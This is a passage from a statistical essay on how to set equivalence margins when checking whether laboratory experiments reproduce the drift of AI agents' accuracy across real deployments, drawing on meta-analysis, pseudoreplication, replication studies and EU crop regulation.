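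If the experimenter knew that μ was exactly 7 and τ² exactly 10, the middle 95% of deployments would lie within 1.96 × 3.16 = 6.2 points of the mean. The prediction interval gives a margin of 8.4, and the extra 2.2 points come from the experimenter's uncertainty about μ and τ, not from differences between firms. It makes sense for a forecast to be wider when the forecaster knows less, but this makes much less sense for a pass mark, because an experimenter who collects less field data will usually face an easier test.

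### What "95%" promises

The interval from −1.4 to 15.4 may contain the true drift of more or less than 95% of all deployments. *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models* (Francq, Lin and Hoyer, 2019) explains that a 95% prediction interval contains 95% of future values only on average over many repetitions. *Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) makes a similar point about confidence intervals, whose stated confidence describes the long-run performance of the procedure and guarantees nothing about a particular interval.

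Repeating the invented study shows how much this matters. Suppose the true mean is 7 and the true τ² is 10, and many experimenters each recruit eight new firms and calculate a prediction interval. The typical interval is too wide, covering about 99% of deployments if its centre is right. But one experimenter in ten recruits firms so similar that the interval covers less than 77%, even with the right centre. About one in 25 estimates τ² as zero and gets a half-width of only 1.7 points, which covers about 42% of deployments.

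Intervals that cover too much thus offset a minority that cover far too little. Nobody can tell from one set of eight firms which kind of interval they have. This lopsided pattern is typical of prediction intervals and fades only with a very large number of deployments.

In this example, the average coverage is also too low, because an interval has about a 91% chance of containing the true drift of a ninth firm, not 95%. The formula treats a single estimate of τ² as correct, and the *t* multiplier only partly corrects for this. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, conclude that the approximation is appropriate only when both the number of studies and the variance between them are large.

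Newer methods carry the uncertainty about τ² through the whole calculation. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, do this by simulation:

1. Draw a value of τ² from the range that the data make plausible.
2. Draw a value of the mean that is plausible given that τ².
3. Draw the true drift of a new deployment from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.

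After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated drifts forms the prediction interval. Noma and Schwarzer tested the method on simulated meta-analyses of 4 to 20 studies. Intervals from the older formulas had coverage below 95%, especially with five studies and small or moderate values of τ². The new intervals generally did at least as well as those of Nagashima and colleagues, whose coverage was close to 95%. However, the new intervals were slightly wider, and their coverage was sometimes a little above 95%.

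For the eight invented deployments, the simulation gives roughly −1.6 to 15.6, almost the same as before. The two methods differ more when the estimate of τ² is close to zero, because the older formula then treats the deployments as nearly identical, while the newer one allows for the possibility that they vary more than the estimate suggests.

### Tolerance intervals and the direction of caution

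An experimenter who wants to state what share of deployments an interval covers needs a tolerance interval. The procedure for a 95%/95% tolerance interval produces, 95% of the time, an interval that covers at least 95% of the population. Francq and colleagues give a simple approximation for ordinary samples that replaces the estimated standard deviation with the upper end of its confidence interval.

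The approximation, adapted to the invented data, starts from the highest plausible value of τ², taken as its one-sided 95% upper limit. This limit is 98 / 2.167 − 4, or about 41, which is four times the original estimate. It gives a tolerance interval of about −6.4 to 20.4.

| Interval | Range for the invented data (points) | What it aims to contain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 3.9 to 10.1 | The mean true drift of all deployments |
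| 95% prediction interval | −1.4 to 15.4 | The true drift of one new deployment |
| 95%/95% tolerance interval | −6.4 to 20.4 | At least 95% of true drifts, with 95% confidence |

The approximation may be inaccurate with so few deployments. In *Capturing the underlying distribution in meta-analysis*, Kiselica, Rothstein and colleagues (2020) simulated five intervals of this general kind, including a prediction interval and several tolerance intervals. Each fell short of its stated coverage in at least one condition.

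A manufacturer may use a tolerance interval to be confident that nearly all future measurements will fall within a specification. The specification is fixed, so a wider interval is harder to fit within it. But if an experimenter uses the tolerance interval as the equivalence margin, a wider interval makes the test easier to pass. Demanding more confidence in the coverage would then weaken the test by widening the interval.

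A cautious margin is based on the lowest plausible value of τ². In the invented data, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 98 / 14.07 − 4, or about 3, so τ is about 1.7 and the margin is 1.96 × 1.7, or 3.4 points. The 90% interval of a laboratory result would have to lie between 3.6 and 10.4. The experiment with a mean of 9 would narrowly fail, because its interval reaches 10.6. This rule is severe because it combines worst-case assumptions about both τ and the laboratory result.

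### Testing against a margin that is itself an estimate

The ordinary equivalence test assumes a fixed margin. A margin calculated from eight deployments would have been different with eight other firms, and ignoring this changes the test's error rate.

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2024), statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration who were not writing on its behalf, have studied the problem for medicines. *A Multivariate Equivalence Test Based on Mahalanobis Distance with a Data-Driven Margin* describes a way to compare two products on several measurements at once. It combines the differences into a single distance that accounts for how variable each measurement is and how the measurements vary together. The margin is the distance that corresponds to a difference of 10 units on every measurement. Calculating that distance requires the measurements' variability, which has to be estimated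 from the data, so the margin also depends on the data.

An earlier test calculated this margin and then treated it as known. To check that test, Wang and colleagues simulated pairs of products whose true distance equaled the true margin. Such products should fail, so a test at the 5% level should pass them only 5% of the time. The simulations covered three and four measurements, normal and skewed data, and samples of 12 to 120 per product.

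The earlier test missed the 5% target by an average of 2.69 percentage points, with misses of about 0.9 points for three measurements and about 4.5 for four. When Wang and colleagues gave it the true margin, which is possible only in a simulation, it missed by 0.05 points or less on normal data. This is good evidence that the estimated margin caused the problem. They note that some error rates published for the earlier test were well below 5%, which means it was too strict and would reject equivalent products.

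Their alternative tests the distance and the margin in one step. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing data:

1. Draw new samples of both products from the original measurements, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate both the distance and the margin.
3. Subtract the margin from the distance, with a correction for bias.
4. After many repetitions, declare equivalence if the 95th percentile of the results is below zero.

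This version missed the target by an average of 0.56 points. Some other bootstrap tests of the same difference missed by much more, one of them by 2.06 points. A version that used the bootstrap but kept the earlier test's approach to the margin missed by 4.61 points, so the bootstrap doesn't help unless the margin varies along with the distance.

#### The same problem with drift

The medicines example differs from a variation-based margin because the 10 units are fixed in advance and only the scaling comes from the data. With drift, the error can be in the opposite direction and make the test too lenient.

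The invented population has a true mean of 7 and a true τ² of 10, so the middle 95% of deployments have true drifts between 0.8 and 13.2. Suppose the laboratory experiment's true result is 13.2, at the edge of that range, and its standard error is 1. It should pass a 5% test at most one time in 20. If the experimenter treats a prediction interval from eight deployments as a fixed margin, the experiment will pass about half the time.

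In a one-step test, the experimenter would check whether the distance between the laboratory mean and the field mean is smaller than 1.96τ, while allowing for uncertainty in all three quantities. With only eight deployments, resampling the firms would be crude. The experimenter could instead repeatedly draw plausible values of τ² and the field mean, as Noma and Schwarzer do, and draw a plausible value of the laboratory mean each time. The laboratory would pass if the distance exceeded 1.96τ in fewer than 5% of the draws.

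For the laboratory mean of 9, this happens in roughly 3% of draws, so the experiment still narrowly passes. A mean of 10 would fail, because the share rises to about 8%. The prediction-interval rule would have accepted any mean up to 13.7.

Measuring more deployments would raise the highest laboratory mean that the one-step test accepts, which is now between 9 and 10, and lower the highest that the prediction-interval rule accepts, which is now 13.7. With an unlimited number of deployments, both limits would be about 11.6. A laboratory that wants to pass therefore has a reason to measure more deployments under the one-step test and fewer under the prediction-interval rule.

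## What can one deployment, or three, tell us?

An experimenter may have only one deployment to compare with a compressed drift experiment, perhaps an agent at their own organisation. They can measure drift in that deployment, but they can't use it alone to set a margin based on variation between deployments, because the observed variance would be 0/0, which is undefined.

In the random-effects model, a firm's true drift is the average drift across firms plus that firm's deviation from it. If one firm's agent has truly drifted by 8 points, the average might be 7 and this firm 1 point above it, or the average might be 3 and this firm 5 points above it. We cannot distinguish these cases with any measurement at that firm.

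A consequence-based margin avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much deployments vary. But the verdict can still depend on which deployment the experimenter has. The invented data from eight firms show this when the margin is fixed at ±5 points and the laboratory result is 9 with a standard error of 1. Against the firm whose agent drifted by 8, the difference is 1 point with a standard error of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. The 90% confidence interval runs from about −2.7 to 4.7, which is within the margin, so the experiment passes. Against the firm whose agent drifted by 14, the interval runs from −8.7 to −1.3, so the experiment fails. It would pass against only two of the eight firms, those whose agents drifted by 8 and 10.

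Real deployments would often fail to match each other too. The variance of the difference between two independent true drifts is 2τ², so if τ² is 10, the difference between two firms has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, give the median gap between two such values as 0.95τ, which is 3 points here. About a quarter of pairs would differ by more than the 5-point margin, so a laboratory that reproduced one firm perfectly would still miss another about that often.

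### More measurements of the same agent

Even a thousand readings from one firm would not measure the differences between firms. The experimenter could test the agent every week, give it more tasks in each test, or save its memory in week 12 and run a hundred copies from that point, but these steps would only reduce measurement error or show how much that agent's score fluctuates.

Treating such readings as separate deployments is pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984) introduced the term in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* for testing a hypothesis against the wrong kind of variation. In one example, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates 1 metre and 10 metres down in a lake, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant result would show that the two spots differ, but not that depth is the reason,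 because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

Taking more samples makes this mistake more likely to produce a false result. Hurlbert imagines a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. An experimenter sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. With 30 samples from each half, a test at the 5% level has a 16% chance of finding an effect, and the chance approaches 100% as more samples are taken, because the halves already differed. If the experimenter sprays small plots chosen at random across the whole field, the chance stays at 5% however many plots there are. In Hurlbert's survey of ecological field experiments, 48 of the 101 that used statistical tests contained pseudoreplication.

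With drift, the same mistake produces a margin that depends on how many tasks each copy of the agent gets. Suppose the experimenter runs many copies of one firm's agent, gives each copy 580 fresh tasks, and finds that they answer 83% correctly on average. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which would suggest a margin of about ±3. Giving each copy four times as many tasks would halve that margin, even though firms would differ as much as before.

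Weekly readings are no better, because their spread includes the drift. If accuracy falls steadily by 8 points over 12 weeks, the 13 readings have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it falls by 14 points, the standard deviation is 4.5 points. The laboratory would therefore get a wider margin from an agent that deteriorated faster.

AI researchers have warned about similar mistakes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on psychological research with language models, gives the example of analysing 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample sizes around the number of independent units instead of the number of answers. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026)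 reports that treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushes p-values far below 0.05.

Which units count as independent depends on the claim. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that characters simulated by one model are not independent, but that a researcher can still generalise from them to that model. Similarly, 20 firms using one agent are 20 cases for a claim about that agent, but closer to one case for a claim about AI agents in general.

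Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, object that the concept of pseudoreplication became very influential with very little critical analysis. Some twenty years after the original paper, Hurlbert pointed out in a reply to other critics that certain experiments without replicated treatments do allow valid tests of a treatment's effect. Neither point justifies setting a margin from one deployment, because τ² is by definition a variance between deployments.

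### From two deployments to twenty

With two or three deployments, an experimenter can calculate τ², but the estimate is very uncertain. The table gives the half-width of the 95% prediction interval for different numbers of deployments. The calculations always use an estimate of 10 for τ² and a standard error of 2 points for each measurement, as in the invented data. The two columns use the two common conventions for the degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of deployments.

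| Deployments | Half-width with *k* − 2 (points) | Half-width with *k* − 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Undefined | 52.4 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The estimated differences between firms are the same in every row, so the half-widths at the top are larger only because those rows have few deployments. With three deployments, the choice of convention alone changes the half-width by a factor of three.

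If the mean drift is a fall of 7 points, the *k* − 2 interval for three deployments runs from an improvement of about 42 points to a fall of about 56. Much of this range is impossible for an agent that started at 90% accuracy, because it cannot improve by more than 10 points. If the interval were used as the pass mark, a laboratory experiment in which accuracy fell by 50 points would pass.

With so few deployments, collecting less field data can turn a clear mismatch into a pass. Suppose the laboratory shows a fall of 20 points, larger than at any of the eight firms, again with a standard error of 1. This result would pass with three or four deployments and fail with five or more.

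Scarce data have the opposite effect on the one-step test, which allows for uncertainty in τ² as well as in the two means. With three deployments and the same variances, even a laboratory result exactly equal to the field mean would fail, because the plausible laboratory and field means would be more than 1.96τ apart in about 6% of draws, above the 5% limit. This result is more sensible, because three such deployments are too few to support a claim of equivalence.

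### When the estimate of τ² is zero

Having few deployments can also make the margin too narrow. Suppose the experimenter had recruited only the five firms whose agents drifted by 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. The observed variance is 2.5, less than the 4 that measurement error alone should produce, so the estimate of τ² is zero. The prediction interval is 6 ± 2.8, or 3.2 to 8.8. The laboratory result of 9 would fail, although it passed the same test with all eight firms. If the true mean is 7 and the true τ² is 10, this interval covers only about 61% of deployments. A margin calculated as 1.96 times the estimated τ would be zero, and no laboratory result could pass.

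Zero estimates of τ² are common in small samples. If the true τ² is 10 and the standard errors are 2, the chance of estimating zero is about 25% with three deployments, 11% with five and 4% with eight. A zero estimate therefore does not show that the deployments all drift alike. For the five firms above, the Q-profile method gives a 95% range for τ² from 0 to about 17.

IntHout and colleagues argue that the true τ is unlikely ever to be exactly zero. They took 441 medical meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect and an estimated τ of zero, and recalculated the prediction intervals as if real differences between studies made up 20% of the variance. In 329 of them (75%), the new interval included effects in both directions. The same assumption for the five firms would give a τ² of 1 and increase the prediction interval's half-width from 2.8 to 4.5 points. This calculation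 is a useful check on how fragile a result is, but it can't justify a particular margin because the 20% is assumed.

### Intervals designed for few studies

The newer prediction intervals, which allow for uncertainty about τ², handle small samples better. Nagashima and colleagues designed their method for especially small numbers of studies and tested it with as few as three. Kronthaler and Held report that their intervals typically reach the stated 95% coverage with more than three studies.

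For the five firms with a τ² estimate of zero, Noma and Schwarzer's simulation method would increase the half-width from 2.8 to about 3.5 points. For the three deployments in the table, it gives about 18 points instead of 48.7. Both are improvements, but 18 points is still about three times the 6.2 that the differences between firms would justify.

### Borrowing τ from earlier evidence

Another remedy is to supplement a few deployments with evidence from elsewhere. In a Bayesian analysis, the experimenter starts with a prior distribution, which describes how probable each value of τ is before the new data arrive, and then updates it with those data. Crop scientists do something similar when they use past trials to estimate the variation among reference varieties.

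Medical researchers have a lot of such evidence. Turner, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application*, analysed 14,886 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a collection of reviews of medical research. At least half of these combined three studies or fewer. They derived 80 prior distributions for τ² from the whole collection, one for each combination of outcome and type of comparison. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, provided similar evidence from 6,492 meta-analyses of continuous outcomes.

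One of Turner and colleagues' examples combines four trials of drugs to prevent clotting after doctors insert a stent in a heart artery. The outcome is major bleeding, and τ² measures how much the log odds ratio varies between trials. The conventional estimate of τ² is 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 30. With a prior for this kind of outcome and treatment, the central estimate falls to 0.04. A general prior for all of healthcare gives 0.16, and a deliberately vague one gives 1.66. Margins proportional to τ, the square root of τ², would differ by a factor of about six between the lowest and highest of these estimates, though all of them use the same four trials.

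A prior also prevents an estimate of exactly zero. In four trials of ear acupuncture for cocaine dependence, the conventional estimate was 0 and the Bayesian estimate was 0.03. In both examples, the distribution of τ² after the analysis was similar to the prior, because four trials contain little information about τ². *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) likewise calls the choice of prior critical when there are few studies.

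The invented drift data show how slowly the prior loses its influence. Suppose one experimenter expects firms to be fairly similar and another expects larger differences. Both use a half-normal prior (the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero), the first with a scale of 2 points and the second with a scale of 5. Neither assumes anything about the average drift. The table gives each experimenter's margin, which is 1.96 times the median estimate of τ.

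| Deployments in the analysis | Margin with a scale of 2 (points) | Margin with a scale of 5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one firm | ±2.6 | ±6.6 |
| Three firms (4, 7 and 10) | ±3.0 | ±5.2 |
| All eight firms | ±5.1 | ±6.5 |

Data from one firm do not change the prior for τ, so the margin depends entirely on the experimenter's assumption. With three firms, the second margin is still 1.7 times the first. A flat prior, which treats all values of τ as equally plausible, does not solve this problem because, as Röver and colleagues explain, it needs at least three studies to give any usable answer.

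Nobody has a comparable collection of past results for agent drift. The variation that Ding and colleagues measured between coding sessions covers hours of work and uses a different scale. Even within medicine, the variation in one outcome may not predict the variation in another. Turner and colleagues found a typical τ² of 0.16 for pain but only 0.02 for deaths from all causes. If an agent's accuracy and tone also vary by different amounts between deployments, a prior taken from one would give the wrong margin for the other.

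Without past data, an experimenter can still rule out absurd values of τ. For outcomes on a limited scale, Röver and colleagues suggest a worst case in which the true values are spread evenly over the whole range. Suppose an agent starts at 90% accuracy and nobody expects it to fall below 50%. Its drift must then lie between an improvement of 10 points and a fall of 40. An even spread over those 50 points has a standard deviation of 50/√12, or 14.4, so τ should be well below that. This limit would exclude a margin of 48.7 points but still allow one of 28.

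In their advice on choosing priors for medical research, Röver and colleagues say that overestimating τ is often the "conservative" error, because it makes the conclusions about a treatment less certain. For an equivalence margin, a cautious prior has to favour small values of τ instead, and the experimenter should choose it before seeing the laboratory result.

### What one deployment does support

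Hurlbert calls unreplicated experiments "neither surprising nor bad". Ecologists often can't replicate a treatment on whole lakes or rivers, and Hurlbert praises the Canadian experiments that fertilised entire lakes for producing convincing results without replicates. Hurlbert objects instead to statistical tests that make tentative conclusions look more rigorous than they are.

An experimenter with only one deployment can set a consequence-based margin in advance and test whether the experiment reproduced that deployment's drift. In the invented data, one firm drifted by 8 points over 12 weeks, and the comparison supports the claim that the experiment matched that drift to within 5 points. The firm could use this result to judge whether a similar experiment might help it decide when to bring in human reviewers. The result would not show that the experiment matches drift at other firms.

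A single deployment can also reveal a gap in a laboratory method. Suppose laboratory tests covered a wide range of conditions and accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. A fall of 14 points at one firm, with a standard error of 2, would be strong evidence that the tests had missed something that happens in real use. Estimating how often it happens would require data from more firms.

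## When do differing deployments let any laboratory curve pass?

If real deployments differ enough, a laboratory experiment in which the agent doesn't change at all can pass as a match. A variation-based margin grows in proportion to τ, the standard deviation of true drift across deployments, so a pass is weaker evidence of a match when deployments differ more.

### How the accepted range grows

If an experimenter measures enough deployments to estimate both τ and the mean drift, μ, almost exactly, the margin is 1.96τ. A very precise laboratory experiment then passes if its drift lies between μ − 1.96τ and μ + 1.96τ. This range is 3.92τ wide, so doubling τ doubles it.

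The range includes zero when τ is larger than μ/1.96, or about 0.51 times the mean drift. If drift follows a normal distribution, at least 2.5% of real deployments then show no deterioration. An experiment with twice the mean drift also passes under this condition, because it is as far above the mean as zero is below it. Once τ slightly exceeds the mean drift, an experiment can pass while showing an improvement as large as the average real deterioration.

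The table applies this to an invented agent whose accuracy falls by 7 points on average.

| τ (points) | Accepted laboratory drift (points) | Wrong results that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 to 9.0 | Neither no drift nor double drift |
| 3.16 | 0.8 to 13.2 | Neither no drift nor double drift |
| 5 | −2.8 to 16.8 | No drift and double drift |
| 7.5 | −7.7 to 21.7 | No drift, double drift and a 7-point improvement |

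The risk that any laboratory curve will pass depends on how large τ is relative to the mean drift. I², a more familiar statistic, gives the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences, but as IntHout and colleagues point out, it also depends on how precise the measurements are. If τ is 0.5 points and each firm's standard error is 0.2, I² is 86%, yet a margin of about ±1 point easily excludes zero drift. If τ and the standard errors are all 5 points, I² is only 50%, but the margin is wide enough for zero drift to pass.

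In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues recorded, the standard deviation between sessions was about two-thirds of the average drift gap, which suggests that the problem could arise with real agents. If none of that spread were noise, the accepted range would run from about −0.05 to 0.38, and an experiment that found no gap would pass. Noise would have to account for at least 41% of the variance to bring the ratio of standard deviation to average gap below 0.51. The ratio could be quite different for deployments lasting months.

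### Real differences or too few firms?

In the invented data from eight firms, the estimate of τ is 3.16 points, below the threshold of 3.57 (7 divided by 1.96), so an experiment that shows no drift should fail. An experimenter can check this with a zero-drift control, for example by erasing the agent's memory before every task so that no experience builds up.

Suppose 20 runs of this control give a mean drift of 0 with a standard error of 0.5 points. The 90% confidence interval is −0.9 to 0.9, which lies inside the prediction interval of −1.4 to 15.4, so the control passes. With unlimited deployments and the same τ, the accepted range would be 0.8 to 13.2, so the control would fail.

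The control passes here because there are too few firms. Uncertainty about μ and τ adds 2.2 points to the margin on each side, and with ten firms and the same estimates the control would narrowly fail. It would also fail without the firm whose agent drifted by 14 points, since the interval for the other seven is 0.9 to 11.1. Including that firm widens the interval enough for a laboratory result of no deterioration to pass. This is no reason to discard the firm, which is a real deployment like the others.

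Adding firms doesn't help when the differences between them are real. The next table shows how often the control would pass if experimenters repeated the invented study many times, with new firms and new laboratory runs each time. The true mean drift is always 7 points, and each firm's standard error is 2.

| Firms in each study | Control passes if true τ is 3.16 | Control passes if true τ is 5 |
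|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 50% | About 85% |
| 20 | About 26% | About 88% |
| 100 | About 4% | About 97% |

Adding firms gradually lowers the control's pass rate with the smaller τ, showing that the control is useless, but raises it with the larger τ, because zero drift then lies within the normal range. A control with twice the mean drift and the same standard error would have the same pass rates.

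The one-step test, which allows for uncertainty in the margin, solves only the problem of scarce data. In the study of eight firms, the distance between the control and the field mean exceeds 1.96τ in more than half of the draws, far above the 5% limit, so the control fails. But if τ were 5 and the experimenter had measured enough firms to know it, the control would pass this test too.

With eight firms, about 44% of the plausible values of τ, weighted by how well they fit the data, are above the threshold of 3.57. It is therefore hard to tell whether the control is passing because there are too few firms or because the firms really do differ that much.

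Both causes appear in an example from IntHout and colleagues, who reanalysed seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. On average the steroids reduced symptoms by 0.51 standard deviations, and the estimate of τ was 0.38. The prediction interval ran from a reduction of 1.60 to an increase of 0.58, so it included both no effect and an increase as large as the average reduction. With unlimited trials and the same estimates, the interval would run from a reduction of about 1.26 to an increase of 0.24, which still includes no effect but excludes an increase of 0.51.

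In medicine, a shortage of studies can't fully explain why prediction intervals so often include no effect. Among the 479 meta-analyses that IntHout and colleagues examined, this was about as common in those with more than six studies (74.1%) as in smaller ones (69.1%). In 97 of the 479, the interval included the exact opposite effect.

### The case for a wide margin

A defender of wide margins can reply that they reflect real differences between deployments. If accuracy falls by 2 points at one firm and 14 at another, no single curve represents both, and a narrow margin would hide this. With a τ of 5 points, a margin of ±5 around the mean would also exclude about 32% of real deployments.

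This is a good argument for publishing the interval, as IntHout and colleagues recommend. It would also be wrong to call a laboratory result unrealistic when it resembles some real deployments.

A laboratory result can lie within the range of deployments without reproducing drift. The zero-drift control does so, though it imitates none of the experience that makes agents change. With a τ of 5, laboratories that find falls of 0, 7 and 14 points all pass, even though a company would plan very differently for each. Anyone with the field data already knows that drift varies over this range, so a laboratory result inside it adds little.

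*Consistency of Effects Is Important in Replication* (Hedges and Schauer, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of five studies, as alike as the researchers can make them, with true effects of 0.1, 0.2, 5, 10 and 20. All the effects are positive, but few scientists would say that the first and last had replicated each other. Hedges and Schauer see such a spread as a sign that the experimenters lack control over something important. Some spread between deployments is expected because companies use agents for different purposes, but a large τ similarly suggests that deployments differ in some important way the experimenter has not yet identified.

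An experimenter could defend a stronger claim by reproducing the variation between deployments as well as the average. If the fall ranges from 2 to 14 points across real deployments, a laboratory that varies its simulated users and tasks should also get a range of results. If it gets 7 points every time, it has reproduced only the average.

### The dispute over replication studies

Psychologists have had much the same argument about what counts as a successful replication. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. News reports concentrated on the finding that only 36% had given a statistically significant result both times. Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, objected that this standard ignores random error. When they simulated perfect replications of 73 of the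 studies, the share of significant results varied from 66% to 89%.

They asked instead whether each new result fell within a 95% prediction interval based on the original one. For a correlation, after a standard transformation, the interval is

original result ± 1.96 × √(1/(*n*₁ − 3) + 1/(*n*₂ − 3))

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of participants in the original study and the replication. Of 92 replications, 70 fell inside and 2 above, and they counted all 72 as consistent with the originals. The other 20 fell below, where chance alone would put two or three. They concluded that some effects had not replicated or that the studies differed in ways the interval did not allow for.

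Such wide intervals make the 72 successes less impressive. Suppose a study of 40 people finds a statistically significant correlation of 0.35, and another team repeats it with 80 people. The prediction interval runs from −0.03 to 0.64, so a replication that finds no correlation counts as consistent. If the original study had 400 people, the interval would be 0.12 to 0.54, and the same replication would fail. Leek and colleagues noticed that some replications passed even though the effect had changed direction. In the published version, *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016), they acknowledged that when the original is imprecise, a successful replication may reveal little about the size of the effect or whether it exists.

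Simonsohn (2016), in *Evaluating Replications*, criticised a related standard, which accepts any replication that falls within the original's 95% confidence interval. If the original was a false positive that barely reached significance, its interval almost touches zero, and about half of replications will fall inside it. A prediction interval is wider, so the share rises to about 79% when the replication has the same sample size as the original. Simonsohn preferred to allow a third verdict, inconclusive, and estimated that about 40 of the 100 studies had replicated, 30 had failed and 30 were inconclusive.

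In a more extreme case from cancer research, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) compared 97 positive effects with their replications in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications, and 94 of the 97 effects shrank. Yet 56 of the replications (58%) fell within the original's prediction interval. The original experiments were small, with a median sample of eight, and Errington and colleagues describe it as somewhat ironic that an uncertain finding is harder to contradict. When they allowed for real differences between each original and its replication, the intervals widened and the success rate rose to 65% with the same replication results.

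These intervals are so lenient because a pass requires only a non-significant difference between the replication and the original. Hedges and Schauer (2019) argue in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication* for putting the burden of proof on the claim of a match, as an equivalence test does. That requires much better data. If the original study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect and the replication is the same size, such a test has at most a 32% chance of confirming a perfect replication, even with a tolerance as large as the original effect.

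Noise in the laboratory at least does not make the rule for drift experiments easier to pass, because the laboratory's whole confidence interval has to fit inside the prediction interval. An experimenter could lose this protection by using the usual method for forecasting replications. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) explains that an interval for a new study's estimate has to include that study's sampling error as well as the variation between studies. That is correct for a forecast, but an experimenter who used this interval as the pass mark would make the test easier to pass for a noisier laboratory, because more sampling error widens the interval.

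Suppose the laboratory mean in the invented example has a standard error of 5 points. If the whole confidence interval must fit, only mean falls between about 6.8 and 7.2 points would pass. If the experimenter instead widened the prediction interval to include the laboratory's error and checked only whether the mean fell inside, any result from an improvement of 7.8 points to a fall of 21.8 points would pass.

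### Controls to run before the real experiment

*Replication studies considered harmful* (2018), on experiments in software engineering, recommends calculating the prediction interval before running a replication, and warns that weak studies of small effects are trivially easy to replicate. An experimenter who plans a drift study can go further and find out whether the margin is able to reject anything:

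1. Choose the rule for calculating the margin before seeing the laboratory result.
2. Run a zero-drift control and an exaggerated-drift control. The second might corrupt the agent's memory until accuracy falls by twice the field average.
3. Estimate how often each control would pass if someone repeated the study with new laboratory runs and new firms.
4. Estimate how often an experiment that truly reproduced the field average would pass, and publish all three rates.

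If the experimenter kept the same eight firms in the third step and repeated only the laboratory runs, the zero-drift control would pass about 85% of the time. With new firms each time and a true τ of 3.16, it would pass about 50% of the time. An experimenter can't recruit new firms repeatedly, but can simulate them from the estimated mean and τ. The simulation should try several plausible values of τ, because eight firms give a poor estimate of it.

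The fourth step is necessary because a margin of zero would reject every good experiment along with both controls. With eight firms and a true τ of 3.16, an experiment that reproduces the field average with a standard error of 0.5 passes about 97% of the time. If the true τ is 5, this experiment passes 99% of the time, but the zero-drift control also passes 85% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes a good laboratory from a useless one.

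In a precedent from crop science, *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* simulated crops that deviated from the reference average by between 0% and 65%, and showed how the chance of passing fell as the deviation grew. The random labels in He and colleagues' annotation study served a similar purpose for agents.

A reasonable standard is for each control to pass no more than 5% of the time, the usual error rate for an equivalence test. If a control passes more often because there are few firms, the experimenter can measure more of them or use the one-step test. If it passes more often because the firms differ widely, the margin can't support a claim that the experiment reproduces drift. The experimenter would then have to cap the margin, narrow the population or compare each laboratory run with its own deployment.

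The zero-drift control is useful only when real agents drift on average. If some improve and others deteriorate, so that the mean is close to zero, a laboratory curve with no drift matches the average and should pass. An exaggerated control made by doubling the mean would also show little drift. The experimenter could instead base the exaggerated control on the decision at stake, for example by making accuracy fall by the 10 points at which a company would bring in human reviewers.

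## What happened when crop regulators took margins from natural variation?

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has based its equivalence margins for genetically modified (GM) crops on natural variation since 2011, according to Van der Voet and Paoletti (2019) in *Equivalence Testing Approaches in Genetically Modified Organism Risk Assessment*. A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the European Union grows it in field trials next to ordinary commercial varieties and measures dozens of nutrients and other constituents. Ordinary varieties of maize, for example, differ in how much niacin they contain, and people have long eaten them safely. If a GM maize's niacin level falls within their range, EFSA's experts have little reason to worry about it.

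The parts of such a trial correspond roughly to the parts of a drift study:

| Crop trial | Drift study |
|---|---|
| Commercial reference variety | Real deployment |
| Trial site | Setting, such as a type of business |
| GM crop | Compressed drift experiment |
| Amount of a constituent | Drift after a fixed time |
| Variance between varieties | Between-deployment variance, τ² |

The analogy does not extend to safety. Resembling commercial varieties is some evidence that a new crop is harmless because those varieties have a history of safe use, which deployments lack.

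Crop researchers can separate the effect of the variety from the effect of the location by planting several varieties in one field and the same variety in several fields. But an AI agent deployment usually has only one workplace, and the laboratory experiment happens somewhere else.

### How the limits work

Van der Voet, Perry and colleagues (2011) describe the method in *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, which is based on their work for EFSA. Each trial includes the GM crop, the reference varieties and a conventional counterpart, which has nearly the same genes as the GM crop but lacks the modification. A difference test compares the GM crop with the counterpart, and an equivalence test compares the GM crop with the reference varieties.

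The statistical model for each constituent is

log measurement = mean + group + site + block + variety + plot error

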